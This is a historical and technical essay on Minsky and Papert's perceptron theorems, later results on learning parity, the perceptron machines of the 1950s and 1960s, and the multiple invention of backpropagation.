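Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, defined the order of a yes-or-no question about a black-and-white picture on a grid of points, which they called the retina. The order is the smallest number k such that a weighted sum of units, each depending on at most k points, gives the correct answer for every picture. This definition favors the perceptron, since it allows any number of units and lets each compute any function of the points it depends on.

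The question "Are there more than M black points?" has order 1, because each unit needs to check only one point. XOR has order 2, and so does "Are there exactly M black points?", whatever the size of the retina. If m points are black, the answer is yes when 1 − (m − M)² is above 0, and a sum over single points and pairs of points can produce that expression.

Some questions that look difficult have a low order. To test whether a shape is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, each unit can look at two points and the point halfway between them. If any unit finds both ends black and the middle white, the shape is not convex, so the order is at most 3. The question of whether the picture is the outline of a complete circle has order at most 4, because three points determine a circle and a fourth can be checked against it.

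Other results were discouraging. If a machine of order 1 has to give the same answer wherever a figure lies on the retina, it can only compare the figure's area with a fixed number. Simple questions can also combine into hard ones. If a retina is divided into three equal regions A, B and C, the question "Are there more black points in A than in C?" has order 1, and so does the same question about B and C. But the order of the question "Are both true?" grows without limit as the retina gets larger.

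### Parity

The extreme case is parity, which is true when the number of black points is odd. Its order is the number of points in the retina, so at least one unit must take input from every point.

The lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* contain a short argument that a machine computing parity needs at least one unit that looks at every point. If a unit does not look at some point p, we can pair up all the possible pictures so that the two in each pair differ only at p. One picture in each pair is odd and the other even, and the unit responds to both in the same way, so its responses to all the odd pictures add up to the same total as its responses to all the even ones. If every unit misses at least one point, the same is true of the machine's weighted sum. But a machine that computes parity must have a higher sum for every odd picture than for any even one, and there are equally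 many of each, so the totals can't be equal.

Four points can form eight pictures with an odd number of black points and eight with an even number. A unit that responds when exactly one of two particular points is black responds to four odd pictures and four even ones, so it does not help tell the two kinds apart.

Minsky and Papert then asked how large the weights must be. They considered units called masks, each of which switches on when all the points it looks at are black. With three points, the right sum is

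(black points) − 2 × (all-black pairs) + 4 × (all-black triples).

Three black points give 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, and two give 2 − 2 = 0. In general, parity needs every possible mask. If the sum must be at least 1 when the number of black points is odd and at most 0 when it is even, the largest mask on a retina of n points must have a weight of at least 2ⁿ⁻¹.

| Retina | Points | Masks needed | Weight of the largest mask, at least |
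|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 511 | 256 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 65,535 | 32,768 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 33.6 million | 16.8 million |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6.3 × 10²⁹ |

The weights for the 5 × 5 retina would not fit in the main memory of even the largest PDP-10 of 1975. On the 4 × 4 retina, the weights take up about a million bits at 16 bits each. Storing the answers directly, as a list of all 32,768 odd pictures, would take half as much. Minsky and Papert thought that for some questions no simple analogue device could store the necessary range of weights once a retina had more than about 20 points. This mattered because much of the perceptron's appeal was that engineers could build it from cheap analogue parts.

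Learning takes even longer. The weight of the largest mask changes only when the machine misclassifies an all-black picture, and then only by 1. A perceptron with a 5 × 5 retina must therefore be shown the all-black picture at least 16.8 million times, and each time it must add up 33.6 million weights. Those 5.6 × 10¹⁴ additions would take the 1975 PDP-10 about ten years and a 2026 laptop about an hour and a half. Each extra point on the retina quadruples the work, so a computer 55,000 times as fast can handle fewer than eight extra points in the same time. A 6 × 6 retina has 11 extra points, and the laptop would need about 750 years.

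The solution here is a better choice of units, not faster hardware. Suppose the masks are replaced with units that count, so that the first switches on when at least one point is black, the second when at least two are, and so on. Their weights alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. If five points are black, the first five units switch on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If six are black, it is 0. A 10 × 10 retina needs only 100 such units, with no weight larger than 1 in size. Each unit takes input from the whole retina, as the theorem requires, but each is itself a simple perceptron. Minsky and Papert gave the general formula behind this construction in the 1967 paper, a few pages before the theorem about enormous weights. So the exponential growth comes from using masks, and a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the inputs and the final sum) can represent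 parity with few units and small weights.

### Connectedness

Minsky and Papert's other famous example is deciding whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two spiral patterns, only one of which is connected, and most people have to trace the lines to find out which.

Suppose each unit receives input from only a small circle of the picture. The picture shows three long horizontal lines, one above another, with a short vertical stroke at each end. Each stroke joins either the top two lines or the bottom two. The figure is connected if the strokes join different pairs; otherwise, one line is separate from the rest.

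When both strokes are at the top, the figure is disconnected, so the machine's sum must be too low for a yes. Moving only the left stroke down connects the figure, so it must raise the sum enough for a yes. The same is true of moving only the right stroke down. No unit receives input from both ends, so moving both strokes down raises the sum by the two increases added together, and the machine outputs yes. But both strokes now join the bottom pair, so the figure is disconnected again and the output is wrong. This is the XOR problem, with the ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

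Minsky and Papert proved that units that each look at a limited number of points, scattered anywhere on the picture, also fail once the picture is large enough, whatever the limit is. On a 100 × 100 grid whose edges wrap round, according to the book, each unit would have to look at many hundreds of points. Rosenblatt's group usually wired its units at random, and there are about 10²⁴² ways to choose even 100 points out of 10,000, so a random selection has almost no chance of including the right ones.

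An ordinary program can easily tell whether a figure is connected. It marks one black square, then the black squares next to it, then the ones next to those, until it can't go any further. If any black square is still unmarked, the figure isn't connected. On a 100 × 100 grid this takes about 40,000 checks of a square, or roughly a second on a PDP-10. Minsky and Papert showed that a machine that moves about the picture can do it while storing only two locations, which takes fewer than 30 bits. A computer of the 1960s therefore had plenty of power for the task if it worked in sequence. A perceptron examines all the squares at once, so it has to compute every unit's response whether or not the response matters.

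Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and similar machines. They reported that the machines usually worked well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the tasks became harder, and that making them bigger or running them longer seldom helped much. The book's introduction gives no measurements to support this. Minsky and Papert saw no value in experiments that ignored limits that would appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size".

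Minsky and Papert did not oppose machines that learn, and they praised Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by adjusting weights on features that suited the game. They thought fast learning requires a good deal of structure from the start. *Perceptrons* therefore supports the case for insight over computing power, since a designer has to understand a problem well enough to choose the right units.

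### Several layers

All these theorems are about machines with one layer of fixed units and one adjustable sum. Minsky and Papert also proved a much weaker result about deeper networks. If the units in each layer can take only a limited number of inputs, a network with a fixed number of layers can answer only questions of limited order.

The limit rises quickly with depth, however. If no unit takes more than ten inputs, a unit in the first layer depends on at most ten points, one in the second layer on at most 100, and one in the sixth on at most a million. Six layers are therefore enough for a unit to depend on every point of a million-point picture. At that depth, the limit on how many points a unit can depend on no longer rules out computing parity or connectedness, though this doesn't prove that such a network can compute them.

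Without a limit on its units, a large enough network can compute anything, so there was no general weakness to find. Minsky and Papert called this "the monster of vacuous generality". In their last chapter, they argued that nobody had reason to expect the perceptron's virtues, such as its convergence theorem, to carry over to networks with many layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile".

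Minsky and Papert plainly labelled this as a judgment, but many readers took it as a result. Papert's essay *One AI or Many?* retells the story as those who revived neural networks in the 1980s saw it, with neural networks as Snow White. Minsky and Papert bring back a heart as proof of her death, but it turns out to be a pig's. The criticism is that they had found serious limits in one class of network and wrongly suggested that this class was the one that mattered. That seems fair, because Rosenblatt's simplest machines were in that class, but the more ambitious networks that he and others had in mind were not.

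### The epilogue of 1988

By 1988 researchers could train networks with several layers using backpropagation and gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the network's error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used backpropagation to train small networks on XOR, parity and similar problems, and wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer machines was misplaced.

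Minsky and Papert left the text of *Perceptrons* almost unchanged because they thought little of importance had happened since 1969, and they added an epilogue that extended their doubts to the new networks.

One of Minsky and Papert's doubts was about local minima, points where every direction leads uphill although there is lower ground elsewhere. Backpropagation calculates the slope efficiently, but a method that always moves downhill can still get stuck. In *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of the original book, Minsky and Papert (1968) had already expected the same trouble for methods that look for the best weights when no weights are perfect.

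They also worried about noise. A network with six inputs can train on all 64 possible patterns, so the program can compute the slope exactly. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ patterns, and the program has to estimate the slope from a small sample. If the true slope is gentle, the error in the estimate may hide it.

Minsky and Papert's more general complaint was that the experiments were tiny and that nobody had measured how training time grew with problem size. One of the 1986 networks gave them some reason for suspicion. It learned to tell whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical, but needed 1,425 passes through the 64 patterns, or 91,200 examples. Its weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4. If a row of 40 inputs needed the same pattern of doubling, the largest weight would be 524,288 times the smallest. Minsky and Papert expected large networks to succeed only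 if they were made up of many small, specialised ones, which was also how Minsky thought the mind worked.

### What came of the doubts

The doubt about local minima was reasonable but mostly wrong in practice, because large networks rarely get stuck in bad ones. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* suggests that early researchers failed to invent backpropagation partly because they distrusted gradient descent on account of local minima. With cheap computing power and data, they would have discovered that the minima large networks settle in are almost as good as the lowest point. This has been observed in large networks on ordinary tasks, but no proof covers them all. Researchers could hardly have found it out on a 1-MIPS computer, so a shortage of computing power helped the mistaken idea persist.

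The doubt about noise has since been proved right for parity. Suppose the right answer is the parity of some unknown subset of n inputs. There are 2ⁿ subsets, and knowing the parity of one doesn't help in guessing the parity of another. The slope of the error with respect to any weight depends on how strongly a certain function of the inputs correlates with the right parity. No function can correlate strongly with many parities at once, because the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to no more than a fixed amount. For a typical parity, the useful part of the slope is therefore around 1/√(2ⁿ).

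An average over N random examples has an error of about 1/√N, so the program needs about 2ⁿ examples to detect the slope, or about a billion with 30 inputs. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a theorem of this kind and reports experiments in which networks learned nothing about parity once there were around 30 inputs.

Yet a different method solves the same problem with almost no work. Each example gives an equation about which inputs belong to the subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With 30 unknowns, a few more than 30 examples are usually enough to solve the equations by school algebra, and a PDP-10 could have done it in about a second. This is the clearest case in the dispute of an idea mattering more than computing power. But if even a small fraction of the examples have wrong answers, the algebra fails, and nobody knows a fast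 method for that case.

If only three of the 30 inputs matter, there are 4,060 possible subsets instead of a billion. By the same reasoning, a few thousand examples are enough to detect the slope, and gradient descent does learn such parities.

The parity that Minsky and Papert wrote about is a special case because it includes every input. Only one subset does that, so a designer could build the answer in. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) proved that whether gradient descent learns this parity efficiently can depend on the network's starting weights. If each weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, training succeeds. If the designer then adds a large enough random amount to each weight, it fails. So even for this one fixed problem, it isn't quite true to say simply that networks can or can't learn parity.

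### Why most tasks are not like parity

Changing one point of a picture always changes its parity, but changing one pixel in a photograph of a dog, or even a hundred, almost never turns it into a picture of something else. Learning from examples works only if similar cases usually have similar answers, as they do with photographs.

Minsky and Papert knew how unusual parity was. In the 1968 chapter, they considered a machine that stores every example it has seen and gives each new case the answer of the most similar stored one. On parity it does worse than chance. If it has stored nine-tenths of all the pictures on a 16-point retina, the nearest stored picture to a new one nearly always differs by a single point and so has the opposite parity. The machine therefore gets almost every new picture wrong. They called the example pathological and thought the method was probably good in many real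 situations.

A theorem about the hardest tasks doesn't show how hard ordinary tasks are. Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons of practical size couldn't compute parity or connectedness, but they could not prove that recognising a face or a spoken word was similarly hard. They thought their examples of enormous weights were typical, and for the tasks people later cared about, this was their most important mistake. Nobody could have settled the question by proof, because a face has no mathematical definition, so someone had to train large networks to find out.

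Theorists have since begun to describe what makes a task learnable. In *The Merged-Staircase Property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied problems in which the answer depends on a few inputs out of many. If each input is +1 or −1, the parity of several inputs is their product. When the right answer is x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single input gives any clue, and training is slow. When it is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network can learn x₁ first, which helps it detect x₂ and then x₃. The second formula looks more complicated but is much easier to learn. Natural tasks probably offer many such partial clues, since a program that recognises fur and ears is already some way towards recognising dogs, but nobody has shown this for photographs or language in general.

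In *Foreword*, written for a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) asks what Minsky and Papert understood that was missing from the networks of the 1960s and 1980s and is probably missing from more recent ones. He finds this more interesting than whether the book killed research on perceptrons, which he considers the wrong question. One possible answer is their point that some problems, such as deciding whether a figure is connected, need to be solved in sequence.

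Kim and Suzuki (2025) reached a similar conclusion about parity in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. They studied a small transformer, the kind of network that today's language models use. Training it by gradient descent to give the answer directly takes a very large number of steps. But if the training examples include the running result after each stage, the network learns to write out these intermediate results, and a single training step can be enough.

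## What the perceptron machines did, and why the work stopped

Minsky and Papert's theorems could not show how well a network would handle real pictures and sounds. But by the time *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, several groups had been building such networks for years, and Minsky had built one of the first.

In the summer of 1951 Minsky and Dean Edmonds, a fellow graduate student who was good with electronics, built a machine called SNARC at Harvard. It had 300 vacuum tubes and about 40 artificial nerve cells, and it simulated rats learning to get through a maze. At first a rat chose turns at random. When a turn was right, the machine used an electric clutch to move one of its 40 control knobs, which made the rat more likely to take that turn again. Minsky and Edmonds had wired much of the machine at random and never fully debugged it, but it still worked because one dead tube made little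 difference.

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the US Navy, provided the money, a couple of thousand dollars, or about $50 a cell, not counting the builders' time. At that rate, a network of a million cells, roughly the size Minsky later thought he might need, would have cost $50 million and used more than seven million tubes.

### The announcement of 1958

Rosenblatt began with a simulation. ONR started supporting his work in Buffalo in July 1957, according to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron*, and a year later he and ONR held a joint press conference in Washington, where he demonstrated a perceptron running on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704. According to newspaper reports quoted in Olazaran's thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the program received pictures of squares, each placed at random on the left or right of a field. After thirty or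 forty examples it had learned to tell left from right, and in 100 trials it gave 97 correct answers.

Telling figures on the right from figures on the left is about the easiest task for a perceptron. If every point on the right has a weight of +1 and every point on the left −1, the sum is positive for any figure on the right. As Olazaran points out, the program had learned nothing about squares. If Rosenblatt had scattered squares and triangles of about the same size over both sides, the program could not have told them apart.

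The press was more excited than this result deserved. The New York Times reported on 8 July that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It said later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech. *RcTorch* (2022) quotes a passage from the same newspaper saying they might also travel to the planets as mechanical explorers. A paper in Tulsa ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Nobody had yet built the machine. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives its expected price as $100,000, a twentieth of what the 704 cost, and its expected completion date as 1959.

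Rosenblatt complained that the newspapers had fallen on the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He had some grounds. He had said only that self-reproducing, conscious perceptrons were possible in principle, and had described translation as a difficult step. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), the headlines dropped such caveats. But he was not a cautious man, and in 1959 he wrote that the perceptron was "capable of having original ideas". Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant at ONR, told Olazaran that a government office has to publicise its work to keep public support, and that the Navy welcomed the coverage. Some of the forecasts have held up well, though they took some sixty years to come true. Ordinary phones now use neural networks to recognise faces, take dictation and translate speech.

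### A room full of motors

Rosenblatt's group had its first full-scale machine, the Mark I, working by about 1960. Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) describes the machine from its operators' manual and dates its construction to 1962, but the laboratory issued that manual in 1960.

A slide projector in a light-tight box cast a letter or a simple shape onto a 20-by-20 grid of photocells. Behind the grid, each of 512 association units took signals from up to 40 photocells and closed a relay when the total voltage passed its threshold. The answer appeared on eight lights, one for each response unit. The machine, which filled a room, stored what it had learned in 512 weights, each a variable resistor turned by an electric motor.

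The builders connected the photocells to the association units more or less at random. Rosenblatt believed that nature wired the eye this way, and he wanted to show that a machine could organise itself without a precise plan. Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, thought the random wiring merely broke up whatever structure a picture had. He once took a small learning machine to Rosenblatt's laboratory and solved a little problem on it in front of the students. By Widrow's account, the Mark I had "a hell of a time" with the same problem. Widrow was a rival and told the story thirty years later, but his objection was sound, and neither of the other main groups of the 1960s used random wiring.

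### Rosenblatt's own list of failures

The Mark I compared pictures by how many photocells they had in common, as Rosenblatt admitted. Two squares, each eight photocells wide, in opposite corners of its 20 by 20 grid share no photocells, so the machine had no basis for treating them alike. But a circle of the same width covers nearly four-fifths of a square in the same place, so by this measure the two were similar. A square of that size fits in 169 places on the grid, and a perceptron needs examples from all over the grid to recognise it anywhere.

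Olazaran sets out several other failings that Rosenblatt described in his 1962 book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*. Perceptrons had to be very large, because they needed a separate set of association units for every scene they might be shown. They learned slowly, and only if they were given the right answers. They couldn't separate a figure from its background or handle relations, such as one object being inside another or to the left of it.

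Rosenblatt ended the book with fifteen problems for future work. He called telling figures from backgrounds and learning abstract relations "the most baffling impediments", and wrote that hardly anyone had made progress on them. Minsky and Papert published their proof about connected figures seven years later. He described the first twelve problems as mopping-up. One of these, which he badly underrated, was to find an efficient way of adjusting the connections in the earlier layers of a network. Nobody solved it to the field's satisfaction until the 1980s. The solution let networks learn for themselves which features of a picture mattered, which made many of his other problems much easier.

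In the book, Rosenblatt also wrote that he lacked an adjustable weight cheap enough to mass-produce and a cheap way to wire large networks. He called the Mark I's motors and plugboard intolerable for very large systems.

### Two groups in California

Widrow's machines came from engineering rather than psychology. In 1960 he and his student Marcian Hoff invented a new learning rule. Rosenblatt's rule changes a perceptron's weights by the same amount whenever its answer is wrong. Widrow and Hoff's rule changes the weights in proportion to how far the sum, before the machine turns it into a yes or a no, is from the right answer. Their first machine, the Adaline, was a single unit the size of a small suitcase. Its weights were memistors, resistors about a centimetre long whose resistance changed as an electric current plated them with metal. A larger machine, the Madaline, took the majority answer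 of several such units. Widrow's group found that these machines could store about two random patterns for every adjustable weight.

Rosenblatt prompted the other Californian project in about 1959, when he toured research centres looking for people who could build better weights. Charles Rosen and Ted Brain of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) took up the problem, using magnetic cores with several holes. Their machine, MINOS II, had 100 small lenses, each with its own photographic mask, so that each photocell behind them responded to one feature of a picture. The results went to 66 units with 6,600 adjustable weights in total, and groups of eleven units voted on each part of the answer.

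In an early test the SRI group showed MINOS II 75 slides of army map symbols, five versions each of fifteen symbols. After 75 passes through the slides it still got about five wrong, an error rate of 7 percent. The group then stopped the test because the projector broke. The errors were measured on the same slides used for training, and a learning machine nearly always does worse on pictures it hasn't seen. Olazaran finds the published reports too incomplete to say how good the machine was, and judges that the results can't have been very encouraging.

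Rosenblatt's last big machine, Tobermory, was designed to recognise speech and named after a talking cat in a story by Saki. It had 45 input units that picked up sound, two layers of 1,600 and 1,000 association units, and 12 response units. Only the 12,000 connections into the response units could change. His group worked on it at Cornell University from 1961 to about 1967, but ordinary digital computers overtook it before it was ready. The first PDP-10, which DEC delivered in 1967, could add up 12,000 weights in a fraction of a second. Altering Tobermory also meant rebuilding it, while a programmer could alter a simulated network in an afternoon.

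| Machine | Date | Adjustable weights | Kind of weight | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNARC | 1951 | 40 | Knobs turned through clutches | Simulated rats in a maze |
| Mark I | about 1960 | 512 | Resistors turned by motors | Letters and shapes |
| Madaline | early 1960s | 1,000 | Metal-plated resistors | Patterns |
| MINOS II | about 1962 | 6,600 | Magnetic cores | Map symbols, aerial photographs |
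| Tobermory | about 1967 | 12,000 | Magnetic cores | Speech |

### Was it a shortage of hardware?

The number of adjustable weights rose 300-fold in sixteen years, doubling about every two years. That was a much faster gain than AI researchers got from their general-purpose computers, but the groups still became discouraged. Even 12,000 weights may have been too few, as Minsky's guess of thousands or millions of cells would suggest.

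But later networks of about that size did useful things. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds, had fewer than 20,000 weights, about one and a half times as many as Tobermory. The main difference was that NETtalk's designers could train all of its weights.

The small demonstrations of the 1980s needed very little computing power. The 1986 network that learned to spot symmetrical rows had only 17 weights. An IBM 704, though slow at multiplication, could have run its 91,200 training examples in about an hour, for roughly $260 in rent. Rosenblatt had the use of a 704 in 1958, so if he had known how to train two layers of a network, a lack of computing power would not have stopped him from demonstrating it.

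A shortage of computers did do harm in another way. The SRI group had no computer for simulations until June 1964, when its neural network project was four years old. Rosen told Olazaran that anyone who wanted to experiment had to build all the bits and pieces from scratch. As a result, three groups of able engineers spent much of their time on motors, plated resistors and magnetic cores. Trying a different kind of unit meant building new circuits, and they tried very few.

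### Training more than one layer

The people involved blamed their failure on a missing idea. Widrow said his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training a network with several layers, and that he couldn't imagine any way to do it. Nils Nilsson, the main theorist at SRI, worked on the same problem for a while and made almost no progress. Rosen said of it, "That was most critical. Everybody was aware of that problem."

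They told Olazaran this after other people had solved the problem, so hindsight could have affected their memories, but publications from the 1960s support their account. In a 1961 review of learning machines, J. K. Hawkins explained that extra layers would let a network compute any function, but that nobody had found a general way to train them. Nilsson wrote much the same in a 1965 book.

Researchers had partial methods for training networks with more than one layer. In the Madaline, the final vote was fixed, so its designers knew exactly how each unit affected the result. Suppose five units vote, the correct answer is yes, and three vote no. One of the three has to switch, so the training rule picks the one whose sum is nearest to yes and adjusts its weights. William Ridgway, a student of Widrow's, found in 1962 that this usually worked. The rule changes the weights only as much as necessary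 and needs no calculus. But it depends on the fixed vote, and once the connections into the final unit can also change, it no longer identifies which unit to adjust. Widrow had a procedure for that case too, which tried changing the earlier layer before the later one, but he reported success only on a very small network and could not guarantee that it would work.

Rosenblatt's book contains a procedure called back-propagating error correction. It sent corrections back from the answer towards the input, but used chance to decide which earlier units to correct, because Rosenblatt had no way to calculate how much each had contributed to the error. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *perceptron*, are therefore too generous in treating it as a theoretical version of the method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams later made practical.

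### Why all-or-nothing units were the obstacle

Rosenblatt's and Widrow's units followed a model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proposed in 1943, in which a nerve cell either fires or stays silent. If the weighted inputs to a unit in the middle of a network add up to −0.8, the unit is silent. If raising one of its weights by 0.01 brings the sum to −0.79, the unit is still silent and the network's final answer doesn't change, so someone adjusting that weight can't tell whether the step was in the right direction. A step big enough to make the unit fire would give some information, but twenty such units have about a million combinations of firing and silence, with no slope to follow from one to the next.

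Removing the threshold, so that each unit passes on its sum, makes the network less capable. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a network of such units can compute only what one layer can.

The way out is a unit whose output rises smoothly, for example by the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the sum. Its output is always between 0 and 1, and with a sum of −0.8 it is 0.31. Raising the sum slightly now raises the output by about 0.21 times as much. That small change passes on to the next unit, and its effect on the final error follows by multiplication:

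- The unit's output goes to the final unit through a connection with a weight of 2.
- The final unit gives 0.6 when it should give 1. At that point its own output rises by 0.24 for each unit of increase in its sum.
- The error is half the square of the shortfall, so it falls by 0.4 for each unit of increase in the final output.

If the first weight's input is 1, the error therefore falls by 0.21 × 2 × 0.24 × 0.4, or about 0.04, for each unit of increase in that weight. Increasing the weight by 0.01 lowers the error by only about 0.0004, but the calculation shows which way to change the weight, and it works for every weight in the network. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

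Backpropagation is an efficient order for these multiplications. The figures for the final unit are the same for every earlier weight, so the program calculates them once and passes them back, layer by layer. Calculating all the slopes this way takes only a few times as much work as running the network once. Without backpropagation, the program would have to change each weight separately and run the network again, which for 12,000 weights means 12,000 runs. For a network of that size, backpropagation therefore saved as much time as switching to a computer several thousand times as fast.

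Widrow and Hoff had already done half of this. Their 1960 rule compared the right answer with a unit's weighted sum instead of its yes-or-no output, which gave a usable slope for a single all-or-nothing unit. The 1986 method generalised their rule to many layers. The remaining step, giving the units in the middle layers smooth outputs, looks small now. But relays and magnetic cores suited on-or-off units, and researchers generally thought the brain worked that way too.

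### Who invented backpropagation

The chain of multiplications comes from school calculus, and engineers were using it on rockets before Rosenblatt's book appeared. The steering at each moment affects the rocket's position at the next, and so on until the end of the flight. To find how a small change in steering at any moment would alter how far the rocket missed by, the engineers worked backwards from the target. The calculation is the same for a neural network, with layers in place of moments.

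| Year | Who | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Henry Kelley, an aerospace engineer | Flight paths |
| 1961 | Arthur Bryson, Harvard | Decisions made in many stages, such as steering |
| 1962 | Stuart Dreyfus, RAND Corporation | A simpler derivation of the same method |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student in Helsinki | How rounding errors build up in a program |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard | Forecasting in the social sciences |
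| 1982 | David Parker, Stanford (published in 1985) | Neural networks |
| 1985 | Yann LeCun, Paris | Neural networks, in a slightly different form |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Neural networks |

In 1967, Shun'ichi Amari in Japan also proposed training networks with more than one layer by gradient descent. Rumelhart had his version by 1982, so the work in the last three entries was done closer together in time than it was published.

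The entries aren't all independent. Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus worked on the same problems and read the same journals, and none of them set out to train a neural network. But at least four people or groups worked out the method with neural networks in mind, if one counts Werbos, who saw the connection early and described it in print in the early 1980s.

Some of the control engineers were close to the neural network researchers. Stuart Dreyfus was the brother of Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of AI. Yu-Chi Ho published a method for training single-layer classifiers in 1965, and in 1969 he and Bryson wrote a standard textbook on control. The textbook contained what was needed to train several layers, but if Ho noticed this, he didn't publish it.

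### One Einstein or several

Robert Merton, an American sociologist, argued in 1961 that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made by only one person need explaining. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and only 34 had four or more. Backpropagation would belong in that last group. In genetics, McCarthy's favourite comparison for AI, three botanists separately rediscovered Mendel's laws in 1900.

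Four groups made the discovery within about a dozen years, which we would not expect if it required a very rare kind of mind. Werbos and Parker were little known at the time, and LeCun was a student. This is good evidence against the idea that progress on neural networks depended on an Einstein.

It is weaker evidence about AI in general. Merton could count only discoveries that somebody had made, so his list leaves out any idea too hard for anyone to have found. His theory also allows for genius. He thought that a great scientist does alone what several others would have done between them, and by his count Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. On this view, someone of Kelvin's ability working on neural networks might have solved Rosenblatt's problem in 1963. McCarthy could fairly have replied that twenty years was a long time to wait for a solution.

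The timing is also evidence that computing power mattered. Three groups found the method for neural networks between 1982 and 1985, whereas the three big projects of the 1960s had all failed to find it. By the 1980s a researcher could test an idea about networks in a few hours on a shared or personal computer, without building any hardware. But interest in neural networks was also reviving for other reasons, so more people were looking, and it isn't possible to separate the two effects.

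### Who paid

Most of the neural network groups' money came from the armed services. ONR supported Rosenblatt and made a small early grant to SRI, and the US Army then paid for MINOS from 1960 to January 1966. Dobson and Mosteirin argue that the military's Cold War priorities shaped early machine learning more than anything else did. The military wanted machines that could land aircraft and interpret aerial photographs, which helps explain why MINOS had to process pictures of tanks.

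Symbolic AI had a richer patron in ARPA, which supplied about 75 percent of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, according to an estimate by the sociologist James Fleck that Olazaran reports. ARPA preferred to give large sums to a few places, chiefly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie, which also got the computers. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Marvin Denicoff, who directed information sciences at ONR, described the gap between his office's support for Rosenblatt and ARPA's backing of the symbolic laboratories. A contract number may not show who funded the work. The title page of *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970) carries an ONR contract number, but ARPA provided the money.

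Competition for funds was one reason Minsky and Papert wrote *Perceptrons*. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers were asking for money to build bigger machines but didn't seem to be getting anywhere. Papert admitted in 1988 that there was "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and that he and Minsky thought misleading attempts at practical applications were wasting money. They were right that bigger machines of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. But some of that money would presumably have gone to people who were trying to train more than one layer.

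### Did the book end the field?

In the usual account, Minsky and Papert's book ended research on neural networks. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), for example, attributes the disappointment to the hype of 1958 and the book's criticism. *Historical Context and Timeline*, a set of university course notes, cites the book as a warning that one work can redirect a field.

The dates don't fit this explanation very well. Hoff left Stanford in the mid-1960s and later helped to invent the microprocessor at Intel. At about the same time, Widrow gave up on networks because his learning rule was working so well in other applications. A single unit with no threshold could adjust a radio antenna to reject a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used the same approach to correct distortion in telephone lines and cancel echoes, and it ended up in even the cheapest modems.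 Widrow said he was happy with this work and frustrated by networks, so he pursued what worked.

SRI stopped at the same time. Rosen said the money was running out and each small advance was getting harder. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it Lisp, and spent up to two years persuading ARPA to pay for a robot, which became Shakey. Rosen found the persuading difficult because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. So two of the three main groups had left the field by about 1966, three years before the book came out.

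In the 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert argued in their own defence that work had already slowed for lack of new results, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets this passage against the dominant story. They were hardly neutral, but the evidence from SRI and Stanford supports them. But their arguments had circulated long before 1969. Minsky had been debating Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and he advised SRI as a consultant more than once. The early researchers whom Olazaran interviewed confirmed that the criticism had an effect by the mid-1960s. The book came too late to cause the collapse, but their earlier campaign may well have contributed to it.

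Rosenblatt kept working at Cornell, increasingly alone. In his last years he also gave LSD to rats, tried to transfer memories between them with brain extracts, and worked on ways to detect planets around other stars. Dobson and Mosteirin write that by 1971 his colleagues regarded almost all his projects as failures. He drowned that July on his forty-third birthday, while sailing in Chesapeake Bay.

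Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the collapse of neural network research to the rise of symbolic AI. He argues that people came to read *Perceptrons* as a proof against all neural networks because symbolic AI researchers, whose young field had new money and institutions, needed their rival discredited. He also holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute. This seems wrong about Widrow and the SRI group, who did not need rhetoric to persuade them to leave. They had tried hard to train several layers, failed, and moved to work that was going better.

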